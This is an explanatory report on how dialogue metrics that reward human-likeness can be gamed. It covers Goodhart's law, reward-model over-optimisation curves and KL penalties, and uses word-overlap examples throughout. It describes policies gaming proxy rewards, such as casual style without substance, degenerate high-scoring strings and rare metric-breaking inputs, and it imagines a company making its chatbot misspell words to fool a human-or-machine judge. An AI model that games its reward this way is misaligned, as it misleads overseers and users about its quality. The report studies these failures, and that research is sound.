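# Can a dialogue metric that rewards human-likeness be gamed by imitating how people write?

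## What dialogue metrics measure and how models are trained on them

A dialogue metric automatically scores what a conversational system writes. Developers want such scores because paying people to talk to a system or rate its replies is slow, expensive and hard to repeat with the same result. In *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019) write that a good evaluation method should run automatically, give repeatable results, agree with human judgement, tell different systems apart, and explain which features of a system make the difference. They knew of no procedure that did all of this. The developer of a system that books train tickets can at least count how often users end up with the right ticket, but open conversation, such as a chat about someone's weekend, has no set task to complete.

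Most of the metrics discussed here score one reply at a time. Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, write a metric as a function f(c, r, g) = s, where c is the context (the conversation before the reply), r is the system's reply, g is the reference reply (the one a person actually gave at that point), and s is the score. A reference-free metric omits g and uses only the context and the system's reply.

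Suppose a user writes: "My cat ran away on Sunday. I still hope she'll come back." Here are four possible replies.

| | Reply | Surface style | Substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Oh no. Has anyone checked the shelters near you?" | casual | useful |
| B | "aw no im so sorry :( what do u do for fun?" | casual | empty; drops the cat |
| C | "I am sorry to hear that. Have you contacted the animal shelters in your area?" | formal | useful |
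| D | "Your cat ran away on Sunday and you still hope she'll come back." | copied from the user | adds nothing |

Surface style means the features of wording and form that can change without affecting what a reply does in the conversation. Substance means whether the reply is relevant, accurate and consistent, and whether it uses what the user said before. A and C differ almost entirely in surface style. A and B sound like the same sort of person texting, but only one of them is helpful.

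None of the four is the correct answer, because no single correct answer exists. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) discuss a very similar exchange from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations written by people. The human reply there was "I hope she does. Do you think you'll ever get another pet?" It doesn't mention shelters, and it shares almost no words with A or C. Somebody else might have asked the cat's name. Researchers call this the one-to-many nature of dialogue, and Yeh and colleagues point out that it makes it unreasonable to penalize a reply for differing from the one on record. Collecting more reference replies helps a little, but nobody can collect enough to cover everything a sensible person might say. Users' tastes also differ. In *Echo-N1*, a report on a companion chatbot, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) note that one user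 may find a reply engaging and empathetic while another finds it intrusive.

### Three meanings of "similar to human conversation"

With no right answer to check against, many metric designers measure resemblance to people instead, but they don't all define resemblance the same way.

Some metrics give a reply a higher score the more it resembles a person's reply, called the reference reply. Gandhi and colleagues use a large language model (LLM) prompted to score replies, known as an LLM judge. It rates how closely the system's reply matches the reference reply in meaning and how much of the reference's information it keeps.

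Other metrics give a reply a high score if it follows from the conversation in the way human replies usually do. One example is MAUDE, a reference-free metric from 2020 that Yeh and colleagues include in their comparison. Its developers trained a model to distinguish the real reply to a context from replies drawn at random.

The last group gives a reply a high score if a judge cannot tell that a machine wrote it. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge receives a user's earlier messages and two replies to the same context, one from the real user and one from a model. It then uses a scale from 1 to 7 to indicate which reply the user wrote. Wang and colleagues chose this over rewarding a match with the recorded reply because the same person could have said many different things in the same context.

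The cat replies show how much these meanings can differ. A would probably score low on closeness to the recorded question about getting another pet, although it is arguably the most helpful reply. C fits the context as well as A does, but a judge trying to spot machine-written replies might notice its stiff wording, and B might well pass as human.

### Where developers use these metrics

Companion chatbots are the most obvious example of models trained on human-likeness scores. Echo-N1's developers trained a 32-billion-parameter companion partly on a human-or-machine judge, a model that scores how likely an utterance is to have been written by a person. *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (2026) describes a smaller model for private chat, trained on scores for several human-like conversation skills.

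The same idea applies in medical schools, where students practise on simulated patients. These are traditionally actors, and LLMs are a cheaper substitute. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) had ten LLMs answer the same clinicians' questions that human actors had answered, 1,095 turns in all. They measured how close the two sets of answers were in meaning, vocabulary and grammar, and emotion, and how closely each answer tracked the question before it. They present the scores as a screening tool for use alongside expert review. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026) combines a similar score with a test in which human raters try to pick out the machine.

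The third case is simulated users. A company can test a customer-service system by having an LLM play the customer thousands of times, provided the LLM behaves like a real customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 real people on the same tasks and rated how closely they matched on an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

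Human-likeness is the goal for a simulated patient or customer, so a curt answer full of typos may be exactly what the developer wants. The user of an AI companion presumably wants good company, so human-likeness there is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the quality the user wants. A proxy can be gamed by raising the score without improving that quality.

### Checking a metric against people

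Researchers usually validate a metric before relying on it. They have people rate a fixed set of replies in context, score the same replies with the metric, and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. They commonly use Spearman's correlation, which depends only on how the scores are ordered. A value of 1 means the metric and the raters rank the replies identically, 0 means the two rankings have no consistent relation, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

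The resulting figure depends on the replies as well as the metric, and can change a great deal from one set of replies to another. In 2021 Yeh and colleagues tested USR, a reference-free metric that combines scores for fluency, relevance and use of background facts. Its correlation was 0.64 on one set of rated replies and 0.06 on another, although both sets drew their conversations from DailyDialog. The first set mixed human replies with those of a simple system, which probably made good replies easier to tell from bad ones.

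LLM judges have improved correlation with human ratings, but unevenly. *DRE* (2025) reports correlations below 0.4 for metrics that count words shared with a reference reply, and above 0.6 for most LLM-based ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026), LLM judges matched human ratings of personalised conversation very closely. But *StoryMI* (2026), on therapy dialogues, finds modest agreement on whether a conversation has depth (0.33) and makes progress (0.36), and almost none on whether it sounds natural or shows empathy, two qualities close to what a human-likeness score is supposed to measure.

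*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports still weaker results from a shared competition. Entrants had to predict human ratings of whole conversations on ten qualities, using only models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The best entry, the organisers' own baseline, averaged 0.168. The size limit must partly explain the low score. But every metric also favoured one chatbot, Mistral, that the human participants had ranked much lower, which suggests a shared bias more than random noise.

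The human ratings that metrics are compared with are not fully reliable either. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, note that raters disagree, sometimes because of personal preference, and that studies often have too few of them. Averaging their scores could therefore rank the wrong metric first. The report also lists robustness against gaming as a desirable property separate from correlation with human judgement.

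### Why a validated metric can fail as a target

A numerical example shows why those two properties should be kept apart. Suppose raters rank A first, C second, B third and D last, and a metric that rewards casual wording and expressions of sympathy gives A 0.7, C 0.4 and D 0.3. If the validation set holds only those three replies, the rank correlation between the metric and the raters is 1. If the set also includes B, the reply that changed the subject, and the metric gives it 0.8, B gets the top score and the correlation drops to 0.4.

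Validation measures how well a metric performs on average over replies already collected. Optimising for the metric searches for the highest-scoring replies, including ones nobody collected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that the harder one optimises a proxy, the more the model may produce responses unlike those that people labelled, and that the correlation that justified the proxy can fail for such responses.

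Gandhi and colleagues provide a realistic example of how a metric comes to be used in training. They compared LLM judges with human ratings on 50 samples. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge, correlated with people at above 0.5 on similarity of meaning and completeness of information, but only at about 0.35 on style and intention, so they dropped style and intention. Because Claude was too expensive to call throughout training, they used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, whose scores correlated with Claude's at above 0.5 on 100 samples. This procedure is careful by the standards of the field, but Qwen's scores could still differ widely from people's. If people and Claude correlate at 0.5, and Claude and Qwen at 0.5, the correlation between people and Qwen could mathematically be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

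### Turning a score into training

The simplest way to optimise a metric is best-of-n selection, which draws n replies to the same context from an unchanged model and returns the one with the highest score. For example, if the model generated the four cat replies and the invented metric above scored them, the user would receive reply B.

Preference training changes the model itself, using pairs of replies with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Either people or a metric can supply the pairs. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) generated seven dialogues for each of 1,800 invented personas, scored them all for human-likeness, and marked the higher-scoring dialogue in a pair as chosen whenever the gap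 was large enough. The cat replies would make six pairs, and B would be the chosen reply in all three pairs that include it.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes new replies, and a score (the reward) determines which of them become more likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several replies to the same context, scores each, and makes those above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The four cat replies average 0.55, so A and B become more likely while C becomes less likely, even though it is just as useful as A. Gandhi and colleagues sampled 16 replies per context, and Wang and colleagues sampled four.

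Developers often add a brake called a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward an amount that grows as the policy drifts away from the starting model. Its weight, β, sets how hard the brake pulls. In symbols, with π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model, training maximises

average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where KL(π‖π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(r|c) / π₀(r|c)) over the replies that the policy writes. Gandhi and colleagues kept the brake light when training on their LLM judge: they give β as 0.001 in one place and 0.01 in another.

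Best-of-n also has a built-in limit on how far it can diverge from the starting model. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites a proof that this divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 draws and 3.2 for 64.

Staying close to the starting model doesn't guarantee safety, however. Wahi argues that a small change can be enough to concentrate a model on a flaw that was already common in its output. If the starting model writes something like B one time in five, a policy that writes only such replies can have a KL divergence of just log 5, about 1.6. Best-of-16 sampling would also produce at least one such reply about 97% of the time. If the starting model wrote such replies only once in a million times, a policy that wrote nothing else would have a divergence of at least 13.8. A KL penalty is therefore much better at preventing gibberish than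 at preventing stock sympathy, which chatbots already produce often.

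## What it means to game a metric

A model that scores well for human-likeness may have learned the surface style of human conversation and little else. To check whether it has gamed the metric in this way, evaluators must be able to tell style from substance in a particular reply.

### The substitution test

A metric depends on surface style if its score changes when a reply is reworded but still says and does the same thing in the conversation. Replies A and C in the cat example differ mainly in wording, since both offer sympathy and ask about shelters. The invented metric in the previous section gave A 0.7 and C 0.4, so most of that gap comes from A's casual wording. Changing the content while keeping the style is just as informative. Reply B keeps A's casual tone but asks about hobbies instead of shelters, and the same metric's score rises to 0.8.

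The test relies on someone judging that two replies do the same thing, which is harder for some features than for others.

A metric that favours short replies would reward a cut whether it removed style or needed information. Shortening C to "Tried the shelters?" removes only style, because it loses nothing the user needs. But if the cat comes home and the user asks how much worming medicine to give her, a reply cut down to "just a little, she'll be fine" has lost the dose.

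The wording of a follow-up question is style, but asking one is substance, because removing the question changes what the reply does. A and B both ask a question, and one way to compare them is to move each question into an unrelated conversation. The question "what do u do for fun?" fits almost anywhere, while the question about shelters only makes sense if a pet is missing. A metric that gives credit for any question rewards substance that is easy to produce, rather than style, but a model can game it in much the same way.

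Hedges can also be either substance or style. "She'll probably come back" and "She'll come back" make different claims, so the hedge is substance. If a model puts "I guess" and "maybe" in every message, including one about the capital of France, the user can no longer judge from them how sure to be, so they are only style.

Sympathy is probably the hardest case to classify as style or substance, because comforting someone is part of what a reply can do. Swapping "I am sorry to hear that" for "aw no im so sorry :(" changes only the style. Deleting the condolence changes the substance, at least for users of a companion chatbot, who may want comfort more than advice. But a generic condolence uses nothing the user said, unlike "It must be awful not knowing where she is". People will draw the line between style and substance in different places, so anyone running the test should set it beforehand.

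*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) turns a similar idea into a procedure for measuring reward models, which are trained on people's choices between replies so that they can score new ones. The procedure estimates how much the score would change, on average, if one attribute of a reply changed and everything else stayed the same. Comparing replies that have the attribute with replies that lack it can give the wrong answer. If negative reviews also tend to contain more typos, for example, comparing their scores with those of positive reviews measures the effect of typos as well as sentiment.

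Reber and colleagues therefore have an LLM rewrite each reply to flip the attribute. The LLM tends to make other changes too, such as correcting typos, so they have it rewrite the result back and compare the two rewritten versions, which both contain the corrections. These side effects cancel out if the LLM makes them equally in both directions and if their effect on the score doesn't depend on the attribute. The first condition may not hold for human-like style, because an LLM asked to make a reply casual may also shorten it, and one asked to make it formal may pad it out. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats perfect rewrites of this kind as intractable and uses an LLM to approximate them.

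### Gaming, improvement, noise and deceit

A model's score can rise without gaming. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) gives the example of a student who studies to raise a test score and so ends up knowing more. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes improvement from gaming in causal terms. Improvement changes both the score and what the score is supposed to measure, while gaming changes only the score. A chatbot that learns to ask about shelters has improved, even if it learned to do so only because the metric rewarded it. A single round of training can easily produce both improvement and gaming, for example by making a model slightly more attentive and much more casual.

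Measurement noise can also push a score up. An LLM judge may give the same reply 5 out of 7 on one run and 6 on the next. Averaging many scores of the same reply reduces this noise, but it won't remove a consistent bias toward lowercase letters.

Gaming a metric doesn't require deceit. A policy trained with reinforcement learning repeats whatever scored well, even if neither it nor its developer intends to fool anyone. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* notes that calling something "gaming" often carries a moral judgement, but this report implies none. A developer can also deceive users without gaming the metric. If a developer wants users to mistake a chatbot for a person and adds typos to achieve this, the score for seeming human measures what the developer wanted.

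### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting trouble from human-likeness scores rests on four claims:

1. The score depends partly on surface style.
2. A model can produce that style without the substance that usually accompanies it in human conversation.
3. Optimisation finds style more cheaply than substance.
4. Nothing else in training protects substance.

If all four claims are true, enough optimisation will raise the score mainly by changing the chatbot's style, while the substance of its replies stays the same or gets worse. The claims are about a particular metric and training run, so they may hold for one chatbot but not another.

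The substitution test checks whether the score depends on style. A metric passes if its scores barely change across a wide range of rewrites. The rewrites should include replies from a policy already trained on the metric, because a judge's scores may be unaffected by ordinary typos but still change in response to new combinations of features.

Reply B shows that a model can type casually without being helpful. Other human-like features may be harder to fake. For example, a model must keep track of what the user said on the second turn to refer to it correctly on the twentieth. Refuting the second claim would require showing that the features a metric rewards are mostly hard to fake.

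Even then, some way of gaming the metric would almost certainly exist. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a proof about "unhackable" pairs of rewards, where no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. Across all possible policies, including those that choose their replies at random, a pair can be unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a version of the result that also allows two rewards that rank all policies in the same order. No realistic dialogue metric meets that condition. But the proof shows only that a bad policy exists, and training may never come near it.

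That is why the relative difficulty of learning style and substance matters so much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) offers some evidence from DPO and related methods, which need no separate reward model. Smaller models, and models kept close to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. This fits the idea that models learn easy features first, but length is only one such feature, and larger models may depend on it less. Training runs in which independently measured substance improved as early and as fast as style would be evidence against this idea.

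Many safeguards could protect substance, such as a KL penalty, a second reward for accuracy, human checks, or repeatedly retraining the metric on the policy's latest output. To refute the fourth claim, one of these safeguards would have to preserve quality in a run that raised the score far enough to reduce quality without the safeguard.

### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind this argument comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a pattern found in data tends to break down once somebody tries to use it to control events. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Neither version explains why this happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which call for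 different remedies.

**Regressional Goodhart** arises whenever a proxy is imperfect. In the simplest model, the metric equals the goal plus random noise. Suppose a judge scores 16 replies, and the top one wins partly because it's good and partly because the judge happens to like its exclamation mark. The winner is probably better than the average reply, but by less than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the form of Goodhart that seems easiest to beat, since one can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores.

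**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimisation produces replies unlike those used to check the metric. Suppose that, in a set of rated chats, 15-word replies sounded more natural than 50-word ones and users liked them more. A metric trained on those chats might always score shorter replies higher, even though shorter is better only within the range of lengths in the data. A policy trained on that metric might then end up answering everything with "lol yeah".

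**Causal Goodhart** occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Close friends often type carelessly and also remember what is going on in each other's lives. Friendship causes both habits. Someone who picked the careless messages out of a chat log would therefore tend to find attentive ones, but training a model to type carelessly won't make it remember what is going on in a user's life.

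**Adversarial Goodhart** involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the perhaps apocryphal story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the reward. A modern example would be a company that learns that a public ranking uses a judge that decides whether text came from a human or a machine, and then instructs its chatbot to misspell a word in each message.

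*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to the earlier essay on which the taxonomy builds, objects that "adversarial" covers too much and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection matters here because regressional Goodhart makes a metric a disappointing target but doesn't by itself make optimisation harmful.

### A toy model

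A small calculation shows the difference. Let each reply have a quality Q and an amount of human-like style Z, both following a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and independent of each other. The metric is

M = Q + 2Z.

The metric's variance is 1 + 4 = 5, so its correlation with quality is 1/√5, or about 0.45. That is respectable for a dialogue metric, even though style counts for twice as much as quality.

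We now select the reply with the highest M score out of 16. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected reply's score is about 1.77 × √5 = 3.95. Quality contributes a fifth of the variance, so on average it accounts for a fifth of that score. Quality therefore rises by 0.79 and style by 1.58. Selecting on quality directly would have raised it by 1.77, but the user is still better off than with a random reply.

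A KL penalty gives much the same result. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(M/β), where β is again the weight of the penalty. In this model, that raises average quality by 1/β and average style by 2/β. Lowering β increases both gains without limit, in a ratio of one to two. This is possible because quality and style are independent, so some replies are both excellent and very human-sounding, and the policy can favor them.

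Suppose instead that style and quality compete. A 20-word reply has limited room for sympathy and useful suggestions, and a training run has a limited number of updates. Say the policy has two units of effort, and each unit raises the score by 1 if put into quality and by 2 if put into style. Putting both into quality earns 2 points, splitting them earns 3, and putting both into style earns 4, so the policy maximizes its score by putting no effort into quality.

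| How the score is optimised | Rise in score | Rise in style | Rise in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 selection | 3.95 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| KL-penalised policy, same divergence as best-of-16 | 4.28 | 1.71 | 0.86 |
| Two units of effort, freely divided | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

The scores are nearly the same in all three rows, and nobody could tell from them which policy had improved.

Researchers who study how people respond to scoring rules use the same kind of model. The student in the earlier example divides time between learning the material and learning tricks for the test, and *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* calls this division an "effort profile". The result also depends on the shape of the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) contrasts people who keep trying to raise a score with people who only want a reasonable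 chance of passing. A policy trained on an open-ended reward resembles the first group.

The all-or-nothing outcome comes from assuming constant returns. If style stopped raising the score after one unit of effort, perhaps because the judge was already convinced that a person wrote the reply, the second unit would go to quality. If each further unit spent on style raised the score by less than the last, effort would shift to quality once style's return dropped below 1. If style raised the score less than quality from the start, all the effort would go to quality. The argument therefore depends mainly on how much a little more style would raise the score, compared with a little more quality, at the point the policy has reached, and less on whether the metric rewards style at all.

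In the effort version, quality does not change, so optimising the metric is useless but harmless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, optimisation damages the goal. This would happen if the model's extra sympathy replaced a useful suggestion that the starting model made.

### Over-optimisation curves

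*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the standard experiment on when quality starts to fall. Human ratings were too expensive to collect throughout training, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies to general instructions. They trained much smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, then optimised GPT-3-style policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score throughout.

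The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R followed

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to each set-up. For best-of-n the peak comes at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain has vanished by d = a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, to take invented values, the best choice is about 43 draws per reply, and by about 180,000 draws the user would be no better off than with a single draw. For reinforcement learning the peak comes at d = e^(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

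They linked the constants a and b to the variants of Goodhart's law. Regressional Goodhart lowers a, the initial rate of improvement. This variant can't explain the downturn, because with independent, normally distributed noise a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score, as in the selection version of the toy model. They attributed the downturn, and therefore b, mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, which they interpreted as greater robustness.

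Later work has found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO-style training, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The formula had half the error of a simple quadratic fit. Correcting for reply length did not eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that removing stylistic biases one at a time may not fix a metric.

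Retraining the metric helps more. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds in which they collected new preferences on the policy's latest replies, retrained the proxy and optimised again. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence. The best results came from keeping all the old preference data and restarting from the original policy each time. Gains shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained under every option they tried. Policies that had already over-optimised were hard to correct with further training. This is the best evidence here against the claim that nothing protects the substance of replies, but the preferences came from another reward model rather than from people, and the policy had only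 410 million parameters.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad and colleagues now offer one. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they prove that the gain from optimisation cannot exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons behind the proxy, and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Their recommendation is to let K grow in line with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one invites over-optimisation.

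Extra data helps slowly because of the logarithm. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the peak by only about 40%. In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in peak gold scores. A plain logarithm did almost as well in several cases, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth. The experiments covered selection and reweighting of sampled replies, but not yet policies trained by reinforcement learning.

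*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used LLM judges to train policies to write stories, with a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes as the gold standard. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human stories, but they were usually worse for training. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by a judge that answered immediately reached the higher peak gold rating. One policy trained by a reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803, on a scale like the one used for chess players, and then fell to 501. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) draws the lesson that better reasoning does not necessarily make a judge more robust to over-optimisation.

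Raychev and colleagues also found a problem with the gold ratings themselves. In one set-up, the policy began 94% of its stories with the same line when its gold rating was highest. The gold model compares pairs of stories written for the same prompt, so it cannot directly penalise a policy for repeating itself across prompts. Its ratings can therefore rise despite a failure that a reader of several stories would spot at once. When a second LLM judge compared the best policies from the two kinds of training, it chose those trained by the quick-answering judges in only 42 of 80 cases, too close to an even split to confirm the gold model's preference.

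It is still unclear whether larger policies over-optimise more. In 2022, Gao and colleagues compared two policy sizes and found that both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites other work in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more, reaching higher proxy scores and lower true ones. In Raychev and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges, a policy with 8 billion parameters peaked at around step 130 and one with 4 billion at around step 320. Their comparison uses training steps rather than KL divergence, so it doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues' result.

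### When a KL penalty fails

One way to stop near the top of the curve is to add a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that this was like stopping training early, because the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved and not on how strong the penalty was. They warned that this result could depend on their settings. A strong penalty can also stop training too soon. When Raychev and colleagues weakened the corresponding constraint in DPO fiftyfold, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122.

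In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy score as true quality plus an error. They show that whether a KL penalty can work, even in principle, depends on how often extreme errors occur. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, yet be no better than that model.

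In a made-up example, ordinary replies score between 0 and 10, but one reply in 100,000 contains a string that makes the metric return 10,000. A policy that produces the string once in 1,000 replies raises its average score by about 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.004. The other 999 replies are no better or worse than before. With a heavy-tailed error, there is always a rarer and more extreme glitch that would raise the average score more for the same KL divergence.

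Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit, as it does in the toy model. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also trace the difference between useless and harmful optimisation to the tails of the error.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best of these in 1% of replies would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03, a small gain for so large a divergence. Their search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so rarer sequences with even higher scores may exist.

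Many human-likeness scores can't have heavy tails because they are bounded, like a probability between 0 and 1 or a rating from 1 to 7. Developers who train on a judge's raw, unbounded output don't have that protection.

However, light tails aren't enough if the error depends on quality, and Kwa and colleagues think this dependence probably explains the downturn Gao and colleagues observed. One of their examples, applied to dialogue, is a judge that scores outstanding and terrible replies correctly but makes large errors on middling ones, with a spread twice that of quality. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling replies that the judge overrates. A KL penalty doesn't correct this, because middling replies are common in the starting model's output and, for the same divergence, exploiting the judge's errors raises the score more than writing better replies does.

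## Metrics that compare a reply with what a person said

Many dialogue metrics compare a system's reply with the reference reply. In the cat example, the reference reply was "I hope she does. Do you think you'll ever get another pet?" A metric can compare the words of the two replies, the meanings of those words, or the meaning of each reply as a whole.

### Shared words

F1, the simplest word-overlap score, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the system's words that also occur in the reference reply, and recall is the share of the reference reply's words that the system used. F1 therefore equals twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of both replies. The table gives F1 for the four cat replies and three others, ignoring punctuation and counting a contraction as one word.

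| Reply | Words | Shared with the reference reply | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (casual, useful) | 9 | 1 | 0.10 |
| B (casual, drops the cat) | 11 | 1 | 0.09 |
| C (formal, useful) | 15 | 2 | 0.15 |
| D (repeats the user) | 13 | 2 | 0.16 |
| "Fingers crossed! Would you adopt again?" | 6 | 1 | 0.11 |
| "Do you think you'll ever get another car?" | 8 | 7 | 0.70 |
| "i am you to do and your is like" | 9 | 3 | 0.29 |

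Reply D scores higher than both useful replies, although it adds nothing. The question about adopting again means almost the same as the reference reply but scores 0.11, while the question about a car, which makes no sense here, scores 0.70.

BLEU, a metric borrowed from machine translation, also counts runs of words. If pₙ is the share of the reply's n-word runs that occur in the reference reply, then

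BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4).

BP, the brevity penalty, equals exp(1 − r/c) when the system's reply (c words) is shorter than the reference reply (r words), and 1 otherwise. Without it, a system could get a perfect score with a four-word fragment of the reference reply, such as "Do you think you'll". For the car question, the four shares are 7/8, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5, the penalty is 0.61, and BLEU is 0.51. The other six replies get 0 because none of them shares two consecutive words with the reference reply.

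By 2016 researchers were routinely using BLEU to compare chatbots. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, tested whether its scores correlated with human ratings. They asked 25 volunteers to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, 100 replies to Twitter conversations and 100 replies from a technical-support forum for the Ubuntu operating system. On Twitter, the version of BLEU that counts single words and pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.36 with the ratings, the highest of any metric they tried. On Ubuntu, no metric had a correlation distinguishable from zero. The raters were consistent, with a correlation of about 0.95 between two random halves of the group.

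Some of the weak correlation on Twitter came from features that have little to do with meaning. Removing punctuation and very common words such as "the" lowered it from 0.36 to 0.20. Replies close in length to the reference reply also had higher BLEU scores than other replies, though people rated the two groups almost equally. The study was small and used only one reference reply per context, but its results are consistent with the correlations below 0.4 that *DRE* reported in 2025.

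The last reply in the table shows how easily someone can game such a score. It comes from *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019), the report on a competition between chatbots that had to chat in character. The organisers made the reply by stringing together several frequent words from the training conversations. A system that always gave this reply would have scored an F1 of 19.6 out of 100 on the test set, just above the best competitor's 19.5. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) did the same with Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations about general-interest topics. Always answering with the ten most common tokens, two of which were punctuation marks, gave an F1 of 25.6, which was 3.6 points higher than the score of a neural network trained on the data.

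These strings look nothing like human conversation. They score well because a real reply is hard to predict but nearly always contains words like "you" and "do", so stringing common words together scores higher than trying to say something.

Word overlap can work much better when the range of good answers is narrow. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU to choose the better of two chatbot answers to a user's instruction, with answers from five strong LLMs as references. BLEU's choices matched the users' 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. This result depended on the quality of the references, and agreement fell to 60.9% with a single reference from a very small model.

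Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in training. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four tests of instruction following rose from 34.3 to 44.6, almost as much as with the reward model (45.9), and human evaluators rated the two resulting models about equally. One of the paper's examples asks for the world population in 2000, in English and Ukrainian. Any good answer contains 6.1 billion and text in both languages, so words shared with a reference answer are evidence of substance. A conversation about a lost cat has no comparable fact that every good reply must contain. Chang and colleagues also trained for only one pass over 5,000 prompts, and longer training might have exposed more weaknesses.

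### Similar meanings

Embedding-based metrics are meant to give credit for different words with similar meanings. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a word, and words that people use in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "pet", have similar embeddings. The simplest metric averages the embeddings of all the words in each reply and measures the angle between the two averages. Another, called greedy matching, pairs each word with the most similar word in the other reply and averages the similarities. BERTScore, from 2019, does much the same with embeddings that also depend on the surrounding words in the reply.

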